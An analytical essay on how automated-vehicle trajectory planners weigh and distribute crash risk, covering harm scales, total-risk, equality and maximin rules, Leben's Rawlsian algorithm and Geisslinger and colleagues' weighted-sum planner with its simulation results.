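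Geisslinger and colleagues are right that a car cannot predict whether a particular person will die or be disabled, but it can estimate the probabilities of death and serious injury separately. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each outcome.

### Money

Governments already use the value of a statistical life to judge whether a safer road is worth its cost. This value is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in the risk of death, scaled up to one death. If each of 10,000 workers would accept $1,420 less a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 lower risk of death, together they would give up $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current US figure, for 2025, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the Department updates for prices and incomes. R Street,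 an American think tank, notes that people often mistake the value for a person's lost earnings, which is how analysts calculated it in the 1960s and 1970s.

The Department's value of a statistical life depends heavily on which studies it accepts. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) used $6.2 million while it prepared a new review of the research. After that review, its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million for 2012, almost 50% higher. The rise since then comes from updates for prices and real incomes.

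Injuries count as fractions of this value. The table applies the fractions in FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* to the Department's $14.2 million. FMCSA is the US agency that regulates trucks and buses. The second column shows what each injury adds to the Munich score.

| Worst injury | Weight in MAIS3+ | Fraction of a statistical life | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.67 million |
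| Level 3 | 1 | 0.105 | 1.5 million |
| Level 4 | 1 | 0.266 | 3.8 million |
| Level 5 | 1 | 0.593 | 8.4 million |
| Level 6 or death | 1 | 1 | 14.2 million |

Another advantage of using money is that it allows safety to be weighed against time. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, ten seconds are worth about 5.6 cents. Dividing that by $14.2 million gives a probability of about 4 in a billion. A planner on this scale would therefore squeeze past a cyclist to save ten seconds only if doing so added less than that to the cyclist's risk of death, assuming no other injury was possible. Any planner that ever passes a cyclist applies some threshold of this kind.

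The main objection is that willingness to pay depends on wealth. A rich person can pay more for the same reduction in risk, so values based on each individual's choices would give the rich more protection. Using a single value for everyone removes this problem within a country. That value then has no effect on choices between two people's lives, because it multiplies both sides equally. The problem could return if a manufacturer used each country's own figure, since the same car would then take more risk to save time in poorer countries.

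Designers also need to check what a dollar figure includes before using it to score harm. FMCSA's *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026) includes property damage, legal costs and congestion in the full cost of a crash, so a planner that used this total as its harm score would trade off injuries against congestion.

### Years of life and health

The other common scale is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction. Suppose a 30-year-old would otherwise live another 50 years in full health. If they die, they lose 50 QALYs. If they survive with a disability that lowers the value of each of those years to 0.6, they lose 20.

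Unlike MAIS levels, QALYs account for how long an injury lasts. A fracture that heals in three months and one that leaves a permanent limp can have the same MAIS level, although the second is worse for the person. This is a strong reason for health services to use QALYs when they compare treatments, and it applies equally to road injuries.

But the scale gives more weight to harm to people who are young and healthy. If a 75-year-old has 12 healthy years left, their death means a loss of 12 QALYs, fewer than the 30-year-old loses through disability. A 30-year-old who already lives with a disability rated at 0.6 loses only 30 QALYs by dying, so a planner that minimised lost QALYs would steer towards a wheelchair user rather than someone on foot, giving less protection to the person who is already disadvantaged. A defender of QALYs can reply that saving more years of life is better when all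 else is equal. That reply is somewhat persuasive for age, since everyone who reaches 75 has also been 30, but much less so for disability, which many people never experience.

A planner can avoid both problems by using an average loss for each injury level and applying it to everyone. FMCSA's fractions, which the agency uses in place of separate QALY estimates, work this way. They distinguish death from serious injury without using a person's age, income or health. They also rest on a judgment that a level 5 injury is 59 percent as bad as death, which some people with such injuries would surely reject. But because the number is explicit, it is easier to argue for a different one than with a score that leaves the comparison implicit in the definition of MAIS3+. Averages of this kind seem the best of the scales available to a planner.

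### The helmet problem

Even with a perfect scale and accurate injury predictions, a planner that minimises harm can leave people worse off for taking a precaution. For example, a car may be unable to avoid hitting one of two cyclists who are alike except that only one wears a helmet. The harm score is 0.3 for hitting the cyclist with the helmet and 0.5 for hitting the other, so the planner will hit the cyclist with the helmet.

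The effect also occurs in ordinary traffic. Suppose a cyclist without a helmet has a 1 percent chance of a collision and a risk of 0.005. If the car leaves the same space for a cyclist with a helmet, the risk falls to 0.003. But if the planner goes closer because of the helmet, and the chance of a collision rises to 1.5 percent, the risk is 0.0045. The helmet still helps, but three quarters of its benefit has gone to someone else, perhaps as more space for another road user. If the planner equalised everyone's risk, the chance of a collision for the cyclist with a helmet could rise to 1.67 percent, which would cancel the benefit entirely.

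This probably gives people only a weak incentive to stop wearing helmets, because a helmet also protects its wearer in falls and in collisions with human drivers. The unfairness remains even if nobody changes their behaviour.

The Munich model avoids the problem for helmets because it does not detect them. But it does account for mass, and a heavy car also protects its occupants. The table applies Li and Okhrin's coefficients to a 1,500 kg automated car hitting a stationary car head-on at 50 km/h.

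| Stationary car | Harm to its occupants | Harm to the automated car's occupants | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 2,500 kg | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.079 |

A planner that counted only harm to other people would choose to hit the heavy car, just as it would choose to hit the person wearing a helmet. When it also counts harm to the people in its own car, the advantage almost exactly disappears, because the heavy car's extra mass injures them more. A helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone else, so steering towards the wearer is much harder to justify.

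The simplest fix is to give every cyclist the same harm score, so that the planner has no reason to prefer either cyclist in the emergency. If it then chooses at random, the expected harm is 0.4 instead of 0.3, so not penalising the helmet increases expected harm by a third. The designers must also choose the common score. With 0.5, the planner overestimates the harm to cyclists with helmets and may shift too much risk onto other road users. With 0.3, it takes too little care around cyclists without helmets. An average over all cyclists keeps the estimate of total harm roughly right, though not the estimate for any individual.

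Designers could instead use the accurate score when choosing a speed and the common score when choosing between people. The car would slow down more near a cyclist without a helmet, but would not move closer to a cyclist because they wear one. This keeps more of the benefit of accurate prediction. However, one trajectory usually changes both speed and distance, so the planner would need a rule for separating the two effects, and its choices would be harder to explain.

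A third repair rewards precaution by giving less weight to people who take none. In the example, multiplying the risk of the cyclist without a helmet by 0.6 makes the two cyclists' weighted risks equal, and with any smaller factor the planner protects the one with the helmet. This shifts risk onto the person who would suffer the worse injury. The person given less weight may be a child who had no say in whether to wear a helmet, or someone whose helmet the camera missed. Many places do not require adult cyclists to wear helmets, and the weighting would penalize cyclists there for something legal.

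A common score is the easiest of these fixes to defend for everyday driving, where leaving all cyclists more room can avoid most of the extra harm. It is harder to defend in an emergency if the planner really can tell that one person would survive the impact and the other would not.

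## Total, equality and worst-off rules for sharing risk

A planner with a reliable risk figure for each person still needs a rule for choosing between trajectories that endanger different people. Geisslinger and colleagues take three rules from the ethics of risk, the branch of moral philosophy about acting under uncertainty. Each rule combines the figures for everyone affected into a single cost J, which the planner minimises.

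The total-risk rule adds up the risks of all n people:

J_total = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The total rule treats a given amount of risk as equally bad whoever bears it. The planner may therefore put one person in more danger if this reduces the danger to others by a larger amount, as a utilitarian would recommend.

The equality rule adds up the differences between people's risks, taking every pair once:

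J_equality = sum over all pairs of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

The idea behind it is fairness, in the sense that nobody should carry much more of the danger than anyone else.

The maximin rule considers only the worst harm that anyone might suffer:

J_maximin = the largest of H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ

The worst-off rule is best known from the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that economic inequalities are justified only if they benefit the poorest. The moral idea is that a decision must be justifiable to the person who does worst under it, and a good justification is that someone would have done at least as badly under every alternative. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that a justification to each person must also consider how well off that person could have been, which he thinks both Rawls and the utilitarians overlook.

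In this invented example, a car approaches a cyclist from behind, and another driver is following the car. On trajectory X the car passes at speed, on Y it brakes lightly and moves towards a barrier, and on Z it brakes hard in its lane. Each person's cells show probability times harm.

| Trajectory | Cyclist | Passenger | Driver behind | Total risk | Sum of differences | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
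| X | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 | 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.3 |

The total-risk rule picks X, the equality rule picks Y and the maximin rule picks Z. The rules give different results from the same estimates, so better sensors would not resolve the difference.

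### Worst harm or worst risk

Maximin would pick Y instead of Z if it compared people's risks, because the highest individual risk is 0.008 for X, 0.004 for Y and 0.006 for Z. Geisslinger and colleagues use harm in their formula, but they refer to "maximum risk" when they apply the rule to the trolley problem. The two versions agree there because every collision is certain, but they can differ a great deal on a road.

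The harm version makes most sense when nobody knows the probabilities, which is how Geisslinger and colleagues introduce the rule. But a planner does have estimates, and a rule that ignores them could hardly distinguish between trajectories, because almost any trajectory past a cyclist has some tiny chance of a fatal collision and so a worst harm close to 1. The designers would have to set a probability below which the planner ignores collisions, and the choice of trajectory could then depend on this cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.5 percent in the example, all of X's collisions are ignored and maximin picks X, the most dangerous option for the cyclist.

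Comparing risks avoids the cut-off but requires information that the car lacks. Geisslinger and colleagues include a term in each road user's risk for dangers unrelated to the automated car, and they acknowledge that the car cannot calculate it. Suppose a truck is following the driver behind so closely that this driver already has a risk of 0.01. The total rises by 0.01 on every trajectory, so the total-risk rule still picks X. But the sum of differences is now 0.018 for X and 0.020 for both Y and Z, so the equality rule switches from Y to X. Maximin applied to risks also switches from Y to X. The total-risk rule is much easier to apply correctly with incomplete information, as long as the car's choice does not affect the missing risks.

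### A counterexample to each rule

Geisslinger and colleagues test the equality rule on a choice between two trajectories. On the first, two people are certain to die. On the second, one of them has a 1 percent chance of an injury with a harm score of 0.01, and the other is certain to be unharmed. The two people's risks are equal on the first trajectory and differ by 0.0001 on the second, so the rule favors the first, even though nobody benefits from that equality. The rule would make more sense if it were used only to choose between trajectories that are about equally good in other respects.

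Their counterexample to maximin compares a 1 percent chance of a harm of 1 to one person with a guaranteed harm of 0.99 to that person and any number of others. Maximin selects the second option because 0.99 is less than 1, even if thousands of people are harmed. The counterexample only works against the version of maximin that compares harms. The version that compares risks correctly selects the first option, because its risk is 0.01 rather than 0.99.

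When applied to risks, maximin still ignores how many people bear them. Suppose one trajectory gives one person a 50 percent chance of death and a thousand others a 1 percent chance each, while another gives all 1,001 people a 49 percent chance. Maximin chooses the second because its highest individual risk is one percentage point lower, even though expected deaths rise from 10.5 to about 490.

Some philosophers defend maximin as a balance between equality and efficiency, since it favours the worst-off without making everyone worse off for the sake of equality. Barrett (2020) argues that no known proof supports this defence, because the existing proofs all become impossibility results once equality is defined to meet a formal condition that any reasonable definition should satisfy. He leaves open whether maximin has some other justification.

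The total-risk rule goes wrong when the scores for many small harms add up to more than the score for one grave harm. Suppose an automated bus can brake so hard that 60 standing passengers each suffer a bruise with a harm score of 0.02, or brake gently and kill a pedestrian, with a harm score of 1. Hard braking has the higher total, 1.2, so a bus following the rule brakes gently and kills the pedestrian. The designers could lower the score for a bruise to 0.01, but the bus would still make the same choice with 101 standing passengers.

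When Geisslinger and colleagues apply the rules to the trolley problem, only the total-risk rule gives an answer, because the total is 1 for killing one person and 5 for killing five. Maximin produces a tie because the worst harm to any one person is 1 either way. The equality rule also produces a tie, because one death among six people creates five differences of 1, and so do five deaths. But the equality rule's tie depends on counting only the people on the tracks. If the vehicle has a passenger who is safe either way, the differences add up to 6 for killing one and 10 for killing five, so the equality rule favours killing one. An unaffected person should not change the result, so this is a further reason to doubt the equality formula.

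Geisslinger and colleagues then change the case so that each of the five people would suffer a harm of only 0.2. Both totals are now 1, but maximin and the equality rule favour hitting the five. They conclude from such cases that no single rule is enough and propose a weighted sum of all three.

### Leben's algorithm

Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) instead bases a crash procedure on maximin alone. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a summary of Leben's article, illustrates the method with a car that can slow down and hit four pedestrians or swerve and hit a wall. The last column adds the expected number of deaths, which the algorithm does not use.

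| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |

The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. For each action, find the lowest chance of survival that anyone has.
2. Choose the action for which this lowest chance is highest.
3. If several actions tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next-lowest chances.
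4. If the actions are still tied when no values remain, choose between them at random.

The car slows down and hits the four pedestrians, because their 5 percent chance of surviving is higher than the 1 percent chance the passenger would have if the car hit the wall. If the two chances were swapped, the car would swerve. A change of four percentage points in each chance would reverse the decision, although swerving leads to far fewer expected deaths in both cases.

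The result can also depend on how the program handles ties. Suppose the passenger has a 0.05 chance of survival if the car hits the wall, and each of the four pedestrians has the same chance if the car hits them. If the program sets aside one person at a time, the next-lowest chance is 0.05 for slowing down and 0.99 for swerving, so it swerves and saves the four. If it sets aside everyone with the tied value, only values of 0.99 remain and it chooses at random. Keeling identifies Leben's procedure with leximin, the standard version of maximin with tie-breaking, and notes that leximin saves the greater number in such cases. But leximin takes account of how many people are at risk only when the lowest chances are exactly equal, which will almost never happen with estimates from real sensors.

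### Would people choose maximin?

Leben bases the algorithm on Rawls's idea of choosing rules from behind a veil of ignorance. People behind the veil know what would happen to each person under each rule, but not which person they are. Leben argues that self-interested people would want the worst-off person to do as well as possible, since any of them could turn out to be that person.

It isn't obvious that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose the worst-off rule. If you had an equal chance of being any of the five people in the example, your chance of survival would be about 24 percent if the car slowed down and 79 percent if it swerved. A self-interested person would surely prefer that it swerved. The economist John Harsanyi argued similarly in 1975 that people behind the veil would maximise their expected value, which favours choosing the largest total. Gustafsson, in *The Difference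 Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, also rejects Rawls's claim about what people would choose behind the veil.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) replies to Harsanyi with a "thick" veil, which also hides how many people are in each position, so nobody can calculate an expected value. If people knew that only one member of a society of 50 was paralysed, they could gamble on being one of the others and neglect that person's needs. This is a good reason to hide the numbers when people choose a society's basic institutions, but a much weaker one in a car crash, where the larger group also faces near-certain death and the sensors have already counted the pedestrians. Leben also says that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that gives the same answer for four pedestrians as for four hundred.

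Leben has another argument against choosing the largest total. In a game he describes, two players each get 2 if they cooperate, but one player can gain 1,000 by exploiting the other, who then gets nothing. Choosing the largest total requires the second player to accept exploitation. Leben thinks a moral theory should make cooperation work for everyone, and that maximizing the total fails to do this. The argument has some force when the gain is a passenger's convenience and the loss is a cyclist's safety, but less when the people on both sides face the same kind of injury.

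Keeling's criticism also relies on continuity, a standard axiom of decision theory. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom says that some gamble between A and C must be as good for them as B. For example, most people would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of death to avoid a certain broken leg. Someone who applied maximin to outcomes would refuse, however small the chance, because death is worse than a broken leg. A follower of Rawls can reject the axiom, but then has to explain why people should accept any lesser harm to avoid the worst outcome.

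### What the algorithm should measure

Keeling also objects to the choices the algorithm makes. His first objection is that a probability of survival cannot represent non-fatal injuries. If one action gives a pedestrian a 99 percent chance of survival but certain paralysis, and another gives a 98 percent chance of survival with no lasting injury, the algorithm chooses the first. Geisslinger and colleagues say that they overcome this objection by estimating probability and harm separately. They cite his second objection as showing that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off, a problem that separate estimates do not solve.

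In his book, Leben treats survival as a stand-in for overall health, partly because large databases of fatal crashes exist. He is willing to revise the scale so that its worst point is the most painful and disabling injury a person could survive. This change would answer the objection about paralysis if the planner could predict such injuries.

Leben also argues that the algorithm should compare gains and losses instead of final positions. In his example, one person has a health score of 90 and five others have 5. One action leaves all six with 30, and another leaves the first person with 99 and the others with 10. The first action gives the worst-off a better final position but lowers one person's score by 60 points, while the second harms nobody. Leben chooses the second because he thinks it wrong to make one person worse off to benefit others.

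In most crashes, it makes little difference whether maximin compares people's final prospects or their losses, since everyone involved had a high chance of survival beforehand. The choice matters if designers multiply each person's chance of survival by their remaining healthy years, which Leben mentions as an option but hesitates to recommend. Suppose one person has 30 healthy years left and another has 5, and the car can give one a 99 percent chance of survival and the other a 50 percent chance. Protecting the person with 5 years leaves that person with 4.95 expected years and the other with 15. Protecting the person with 30 years leaves that person with 29.7 expected years and the other with 2.5. If maximin compares final prospects, it protects the person with 5 years, because 4.95 is higher than 2.5. If it minimises the largest loss, and both people had a 99 percent chance of survival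 beforehand, it protects the person with 30 years, who would otherwise lose 14.7 expected years.

Leben responds to the counterintuitive verdict that the car should hit four pedestrians by arguing that any moral rule gives such results if people follow it consistently. That is true, and the bus example shows it for the total-risk rule. But some rules are more counterintuitive than others. Maximin's verdict adds almost three expected deaths just to raise the lowest chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.05, which is a serious objection to the rule.

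Leben predicts that a car that minimises total harm would have fewer collisions, while one using his maximin algorithm might have fewer fatal collisions. He suggests testing this in a simulation with millions of interactions. Fewer fatal collisions would make the case for maximin much stronger. The dilemma in the table is evidence against that result, but it is unclear how much the dilemma would matter among ordinary interactions, where Leben expects both cars to drive similarly.

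Leben's proposal for ordinary driving is also less strict than his crash procedure. Each obstacle pushes the car away in proportion to the harm a collision would do to the worst-off person, while the destination pulls the car forward. He accepts that a strong enough pull could overcome the push. In effect, this trades the worst-off person's safety against the car's progress, so someone has to set the strength of the pull.

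Even a sound argument for maximin might not justify requiring it in every car. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, list Leben's algorithm among proposals that rest on a particular moral doctrine. They draw on Rawls's later work to argue that reasonable people in a liberal democracy will always hold incompatible doctrines, so rules for automated cars should start from commitments that all reasonable citizens share. An argument from a veil of ignorance that only some citizens accept would fail this standard, as would a purely utilitarian argument for the total-risk rule.

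### When small harms should not add up

The bus example suggests a compromise, known as limited aggregation, between adding up all harms and looking only at the worst-off. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or run an equal risk of starting a rock slide that would destroy a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should risk the rock slide. Following the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, he proposes that, other things being equal, we should minimise the sum of only the relevant harms, though he makes exceptions for people at fault. A harm is relevant if it gives someone a strong enough claim compared with the claims on the other side.

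Suppose a harm counts only if it is at least a tenth as grave as the worst harm at stake. The bus passengers' bruises, at 0.02, then do not count against the pedestrian's death, so the bus brakes hard. If two groups face equally grave injuries, all the harms count and the bus protects the larger group. When harms are certain to happen, this rule matches most people's judgments better than the total, equality or worst-off rule does.

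Applying it to risks is harder. Kauppinen writes of expected harms but leaves open whether to compare their gravity before or after multiplying by probability. If the planner compares gravity before multiplying, a bruise never counts against a death, however unlikely the death is. The bus would then have to throw 60 passengers about at almost every stop to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone.

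If the planner compares after multiplying, the bus can drive normally, because a one-in-a-million chance of death is a much weaker claim than a certain bruise. But the planner can then end up ignoring deaths when the risk is spread over many people. In Hansson's gas leak, each neighbour's 0.1 percent chance of dying is far below a tenth of the repairman's 90 percent, so the planner counts none of the neighbours and releases the gas, with ten expected deaths. A planner who compares before multiplying would not release it, because all the possible harms are deaths and all of them count.

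Whether the planner compares harms before or after multiplying by probability also affects the choice between X, Y and Z. Suppose a harm counts only if it is at least a third as grave as the worst one. If the planner compares before multiplying, the threshold is a severity of about 0.27, and the risks that count add up to 0.008 for X, 0.008 for Y and 0.006 for Z. The planner picks Z, as maximin does. If it compares after multiplying, the threshold is a risk of about 0.0027, the sums are 0.008, 0.012 and 0.014, and it picks X, as the total-risk rule does. Comparing after multiplying seems better for everyday driving, because comparing before would allow almost any small harm in order to avoid a negligible chance of death. The gas leak shows that comparing after multiplying needs a separate check on the expected number of deaths.

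Another problem with limited aggregation is that when a planner samples a finite number of trajectories, its choice between two of them can depend on whether it also finds a third that it rejects. Suppose trajectory A kills one person, B injures ten people with a harm of 0.15 each, and C injures 200 people with a harm of 0.02 each, all with certainty. If the threshold is a tenth of the worst harm at stake, a planner that finds only B and C compares totals of 1.5 and 4 and picks B. If it also finds A, the worst harm at stake rises to 1, so the injuries on C no longer count and the planner picks C, which injures 200 people instead of ten.

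## Several principles in one cost function

The total-risk, equality and maximin rules lead to three different choices among trajectories X, Y and Z, and each rule sometimes gives a result that few people would accept. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore combined all three in one planner, and added a discount for people responsible for the danger and a limit on acceptable risk. They published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 and released the code.

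### Four steps to a trajectory

The planner first samples trajectories around a reference path to the destination. It describes each position by the distance along that path and the sideways distance from it. It then generates a smooth curve to each combination of target speed and sideways position. Five sideways positions and six speeds, for example, give 30 trajectories. Geisslinger plans two seconds ahead, because longer periods needed more computing time and improved the results little. For each trajectory, the software calculates a risk for every road user it has detected.

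In the second step, the planner sorts the trajectories into four validity levels, from best to worst:

1. The trajectory is valid.
2. Its risk exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
3. It leads to a collision.
4. It is physically impossible for the car.

The third step gives a cost to each trajectory in the best level that has any. If valid trajectories exist, the cost is

J_total = J_risk + J_comfort + J_mobility

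The comfort term penalises harsh acceleration, and the mobility term penalises slow progress. If no trajectory is valid, the planner drops both terms and uses J_risk alone. In the fourth step, it selects the trajectory with the lowest cost.

A passenger's time can therefore outweigh a cyclist's safety as long as the risk stays below the limit. Once every trajectory exceeds the limit, the passenger's time no longer affects the choice.

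### What the risk limit does

Geisslinger demonstrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because the cost function allows more risk to regain the target speed the further the car falls below it. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, all the overtaking trajectories are invalid and the car stays behind the scooter, even though the planner has no separate rule about overtaking. The planning period must be longer than one second, which is too short to assess the danger of the manoeuvre.

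A limit on single trajectories can be less strict than it looks. If the harm score is the probability of a serious injury, a car that exposed people to a risk of 10⁻⁵ in every two-second period would cause about one serious injury every 56 hours, because an hour contains 1,800 such periods. A real car would rarely be so close to the limit, but a regulator would also have to check how often it gets there.

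If the limit is so low that ordinary traffic exceeds it, the planner almost never finds a valid trajectory, so it nearly always ignores comfort and progress.

### The weighted sum

The risk cost combines four terms:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

J_B is the average risk across the n people, and J_E is the average difference per pair. J_M is the worst harm raised to a power γ of at least 1. The weights w_B, w_E and w_M set how much each term counts.

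The responsibility term J_R reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is responsible for the danger. It adds up rᵢ · Rᵢ for all road users, where rᵢ is 0 for someone with no responsibility and always stays below 1. To determine responsibility, the planner calculates the area that each road user can reach at each moment without breaking traffic law or the laws of physics. If a possible collision with a cyclist lies outside that area, the cyclist could only be there by breaking a rule, so the planner treats the cyclist as responsible. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small rᵢ whatever they do, because their vehicles' mass and speed endanger others. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values to future research.

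The formula for this term in their 2022 preprint contains a mistake. It divides J_B by the number of road users but does not divide J_R, so the combined weight on person i's risk in these two terms is

w_B · (1/n − rᵢ)

With four road users and an rᵢ of 0.5, this is −0.25 · w_B. Because the value is negative, these terms reward the planner for putting the responsible person in more danger, which the preprint explicitly rules out. Geisslinger's thesis warns that a badly scaled discount would amount to punishment, and it divides J_R by n as well. The weight is then w_B · (1 − rᵢ)/n, or 0.125 · w_B in the example, and cannot be negative. The mistake did not affect the published test, because the researchers had switched off the responsibility term.

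### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and highways. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The winning programs in a 2023 competition on the same simulation platform solved only 36 to 50 percent of their scenarios, so the test provides little evidence about how often crashes would happen on real roads.

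The researchers compared three planners. The "ethical" planner used the total-risk, equality and maximin terms with equal weights, the "selfish" one minimised only the automated car's own risk, and the "standard" one ignored risk. The researchers left out responsibility because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so it was always up to the car to avoid a collision.

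The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the other values were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner left the car's own risk about the same as the selfish planner did, but put other road users, especially vulnerable ones, at much lower risk.

The harm in the simulated crashes only partly matched the calculated risks. Vulnerable road users suffered less harm under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, but third parties as a whole suffered similar harm under both, even though their calculated risks were clearly lower under the ethical planner. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

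In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights from a survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. He also tested each rule alone. The table gives the sum of the harm scores from all crashes. "Others" means everyone outside the automated car, including vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Automated car | Others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
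| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the reduction in harm came from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner caused little more than half the harm of the standard one. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one reduced total harm by only 2 percent but distributed it differently. Harm to vulnerable road users fell by 1.91, while harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07 and to those in the automated car by 0.51.

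The results give little reason to prefer the mixture to the total-risk rule alone. The mixture did better only for vulnerable road users, and the difference of 0.08 is less than the harm from a single serious crash. Maximin alone caused almost as much harm as ignoring risk, and it was much worse for vulnerable road users than the other two rules. This is probably because a severe but very unlikely collision can lead the planner to give too little weight to a likely one.

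When Geisslinger tested the three rules separately, the automated car had the lowest calculated risks of any group but suffered the most harm in simulation. He attributes this mainly to crashes into fixed objects and the edge of the road, which the planner does not count because it calculates risk from the predicted movements of other road users.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk reduced harm much more than replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one. With a limit of 10⁻⁵, the ethical planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and each group's share of it hardly changed. At 10⁻⁶, the total rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulation, where slowing down or stopping can cause crashes because other road users don't react. If he is right, these numbers cannot show which limit would be best on a real road.

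### How the exponent changes the choice

The maximin term leaves out probability, so it is usually far larger than the other two. In the example with X, Y and Z, the worst harm is 0.8 or 0.3, while the average risks are all below 0.005. Without an exponent, the maximin term would determine almost every choice, even with equal weights. Geisslinger set the exponent γ by experiment so that the average maximin cost would be similar in range to the other costs.

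The table applies the weighted sum to X, Y and Z, with every weight set to 1 and no responsibility discount.

| Trajectory | Average risk | Average difference | Worst harm | Cost at γ = 26 | Cost at γ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.0030 | 0.0053 | 0.8 | 0.0114 | 0.0096 |
| Y | 0.0040 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0070 | 0.0052 |
| Z | 0.0047 | 0.0013 | 0.3 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |

The planner picks Z at γ = 26 and Y at γ = 30, switching at about 27.9. Compared with Y, Z makes a collision with the cyclist four times as likely but much less severe. An engineer who adjusts γ to bring the terms into a similar range is therefore also deciding how much extra risk of a moderate injury to accept to avoid a grave one.

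Publishing the weights would not reveal this decision, and readers cannot interpret the maximin weight without also knowing γ. Raising γ from 26 to 30 has the same effect as cutting the maximin weight by 59 percent for a harm of 0.8 and by 19 percent for a harm of 0.95, but it changes nothing for a harm of 1.

The planner's choice also depends on how many people the software detects. Suppose seven pedestrians nearby are not at risk on any of the three trajectories. They lower the averages in J_B and J_E but do not change the worst harm. At γ = 30, the costs become 0.0039 for X, 0.0043 for Y and 0.0037 for Z, so the planner switches from Y to Z because of people who are in no danger. Geisslinger and colleagues use averages so that the weights work equally well for any number of road users. For that to happen, the planner would at least have to leave out people whose risk is the same on every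 trajectory.

### Can the principles be combined?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner takes principles out of the theories they belong to, and that these principles can conflict. Utilitarians minimise total harm because they think nothing else matters in itself, so they have no reason to accept more harm for the sake of equality. Rawls defended his principle as a rule for the basic institutions of a society, and it does not follow that a car should apply it to the worst possible collision. Once the principles are separated from their theories, none of the theories determines how much weight each principle should get.

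Medical ethics has had a similar dispute. A well-known textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress relies on four principles, which include respecting patients' choices and doing no harm. Bernard Gert and his co-authors replied that such a list gives doctors no way to resolve conflicts between the principles. Kirchmair and Paulo cite both books.

Besides the counterexamples to each single rule, Geisslinger and colleagues cite a European Commission expert group that recommended using shared ethical principles to manage risk. When their paper came out, Poszler said that earlier attempts to apply traditional theories had reached a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. In her remarks, quoted in European Scientist's *safer algorithm for self drive cars*, she defends the use of probabilities but does not explain how to choose the weights.

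A cost function is not flawed just because its terms oppose each other, as speed and safety do. A person can consistently care about both the total harm and how it is shared. In Geisslinger's survey, 80.6 percent of participants gave answers that fit some set of weights for the three principles, while random answers would do so only about 7 percent of the time. A weighted sum can therefore describe many people's judgments. But Kirchmair and Paulo's objection still applies to the choice of weights, which needs its own justification.

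### Who should set the weights and the limit?

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example. They want a social consensus among all road users to set the final values, and they also consider letting countries, cultures or even individual users choose different weights. The Technical University of Munich, where they developed the planner, also said that future versions should consider cultural differences, and announced road tests with its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

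Individual choice is hard to defend, because the person choosing would also decide how much danger other people face. None of the three principles explicitly favours the passenger, but they affect the passenger differently. In Geisslinger's simulations, harm in the automated car ranged from 9.32 with the total-risk rule to 16.26 with maximin, so a self-interested passenger would choose total risk. Cyclists and pedestrians would choose equality, which gave them the least harm. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that passengers' wish for protection gives manufacturers a reason to build cars that put their passengers first.

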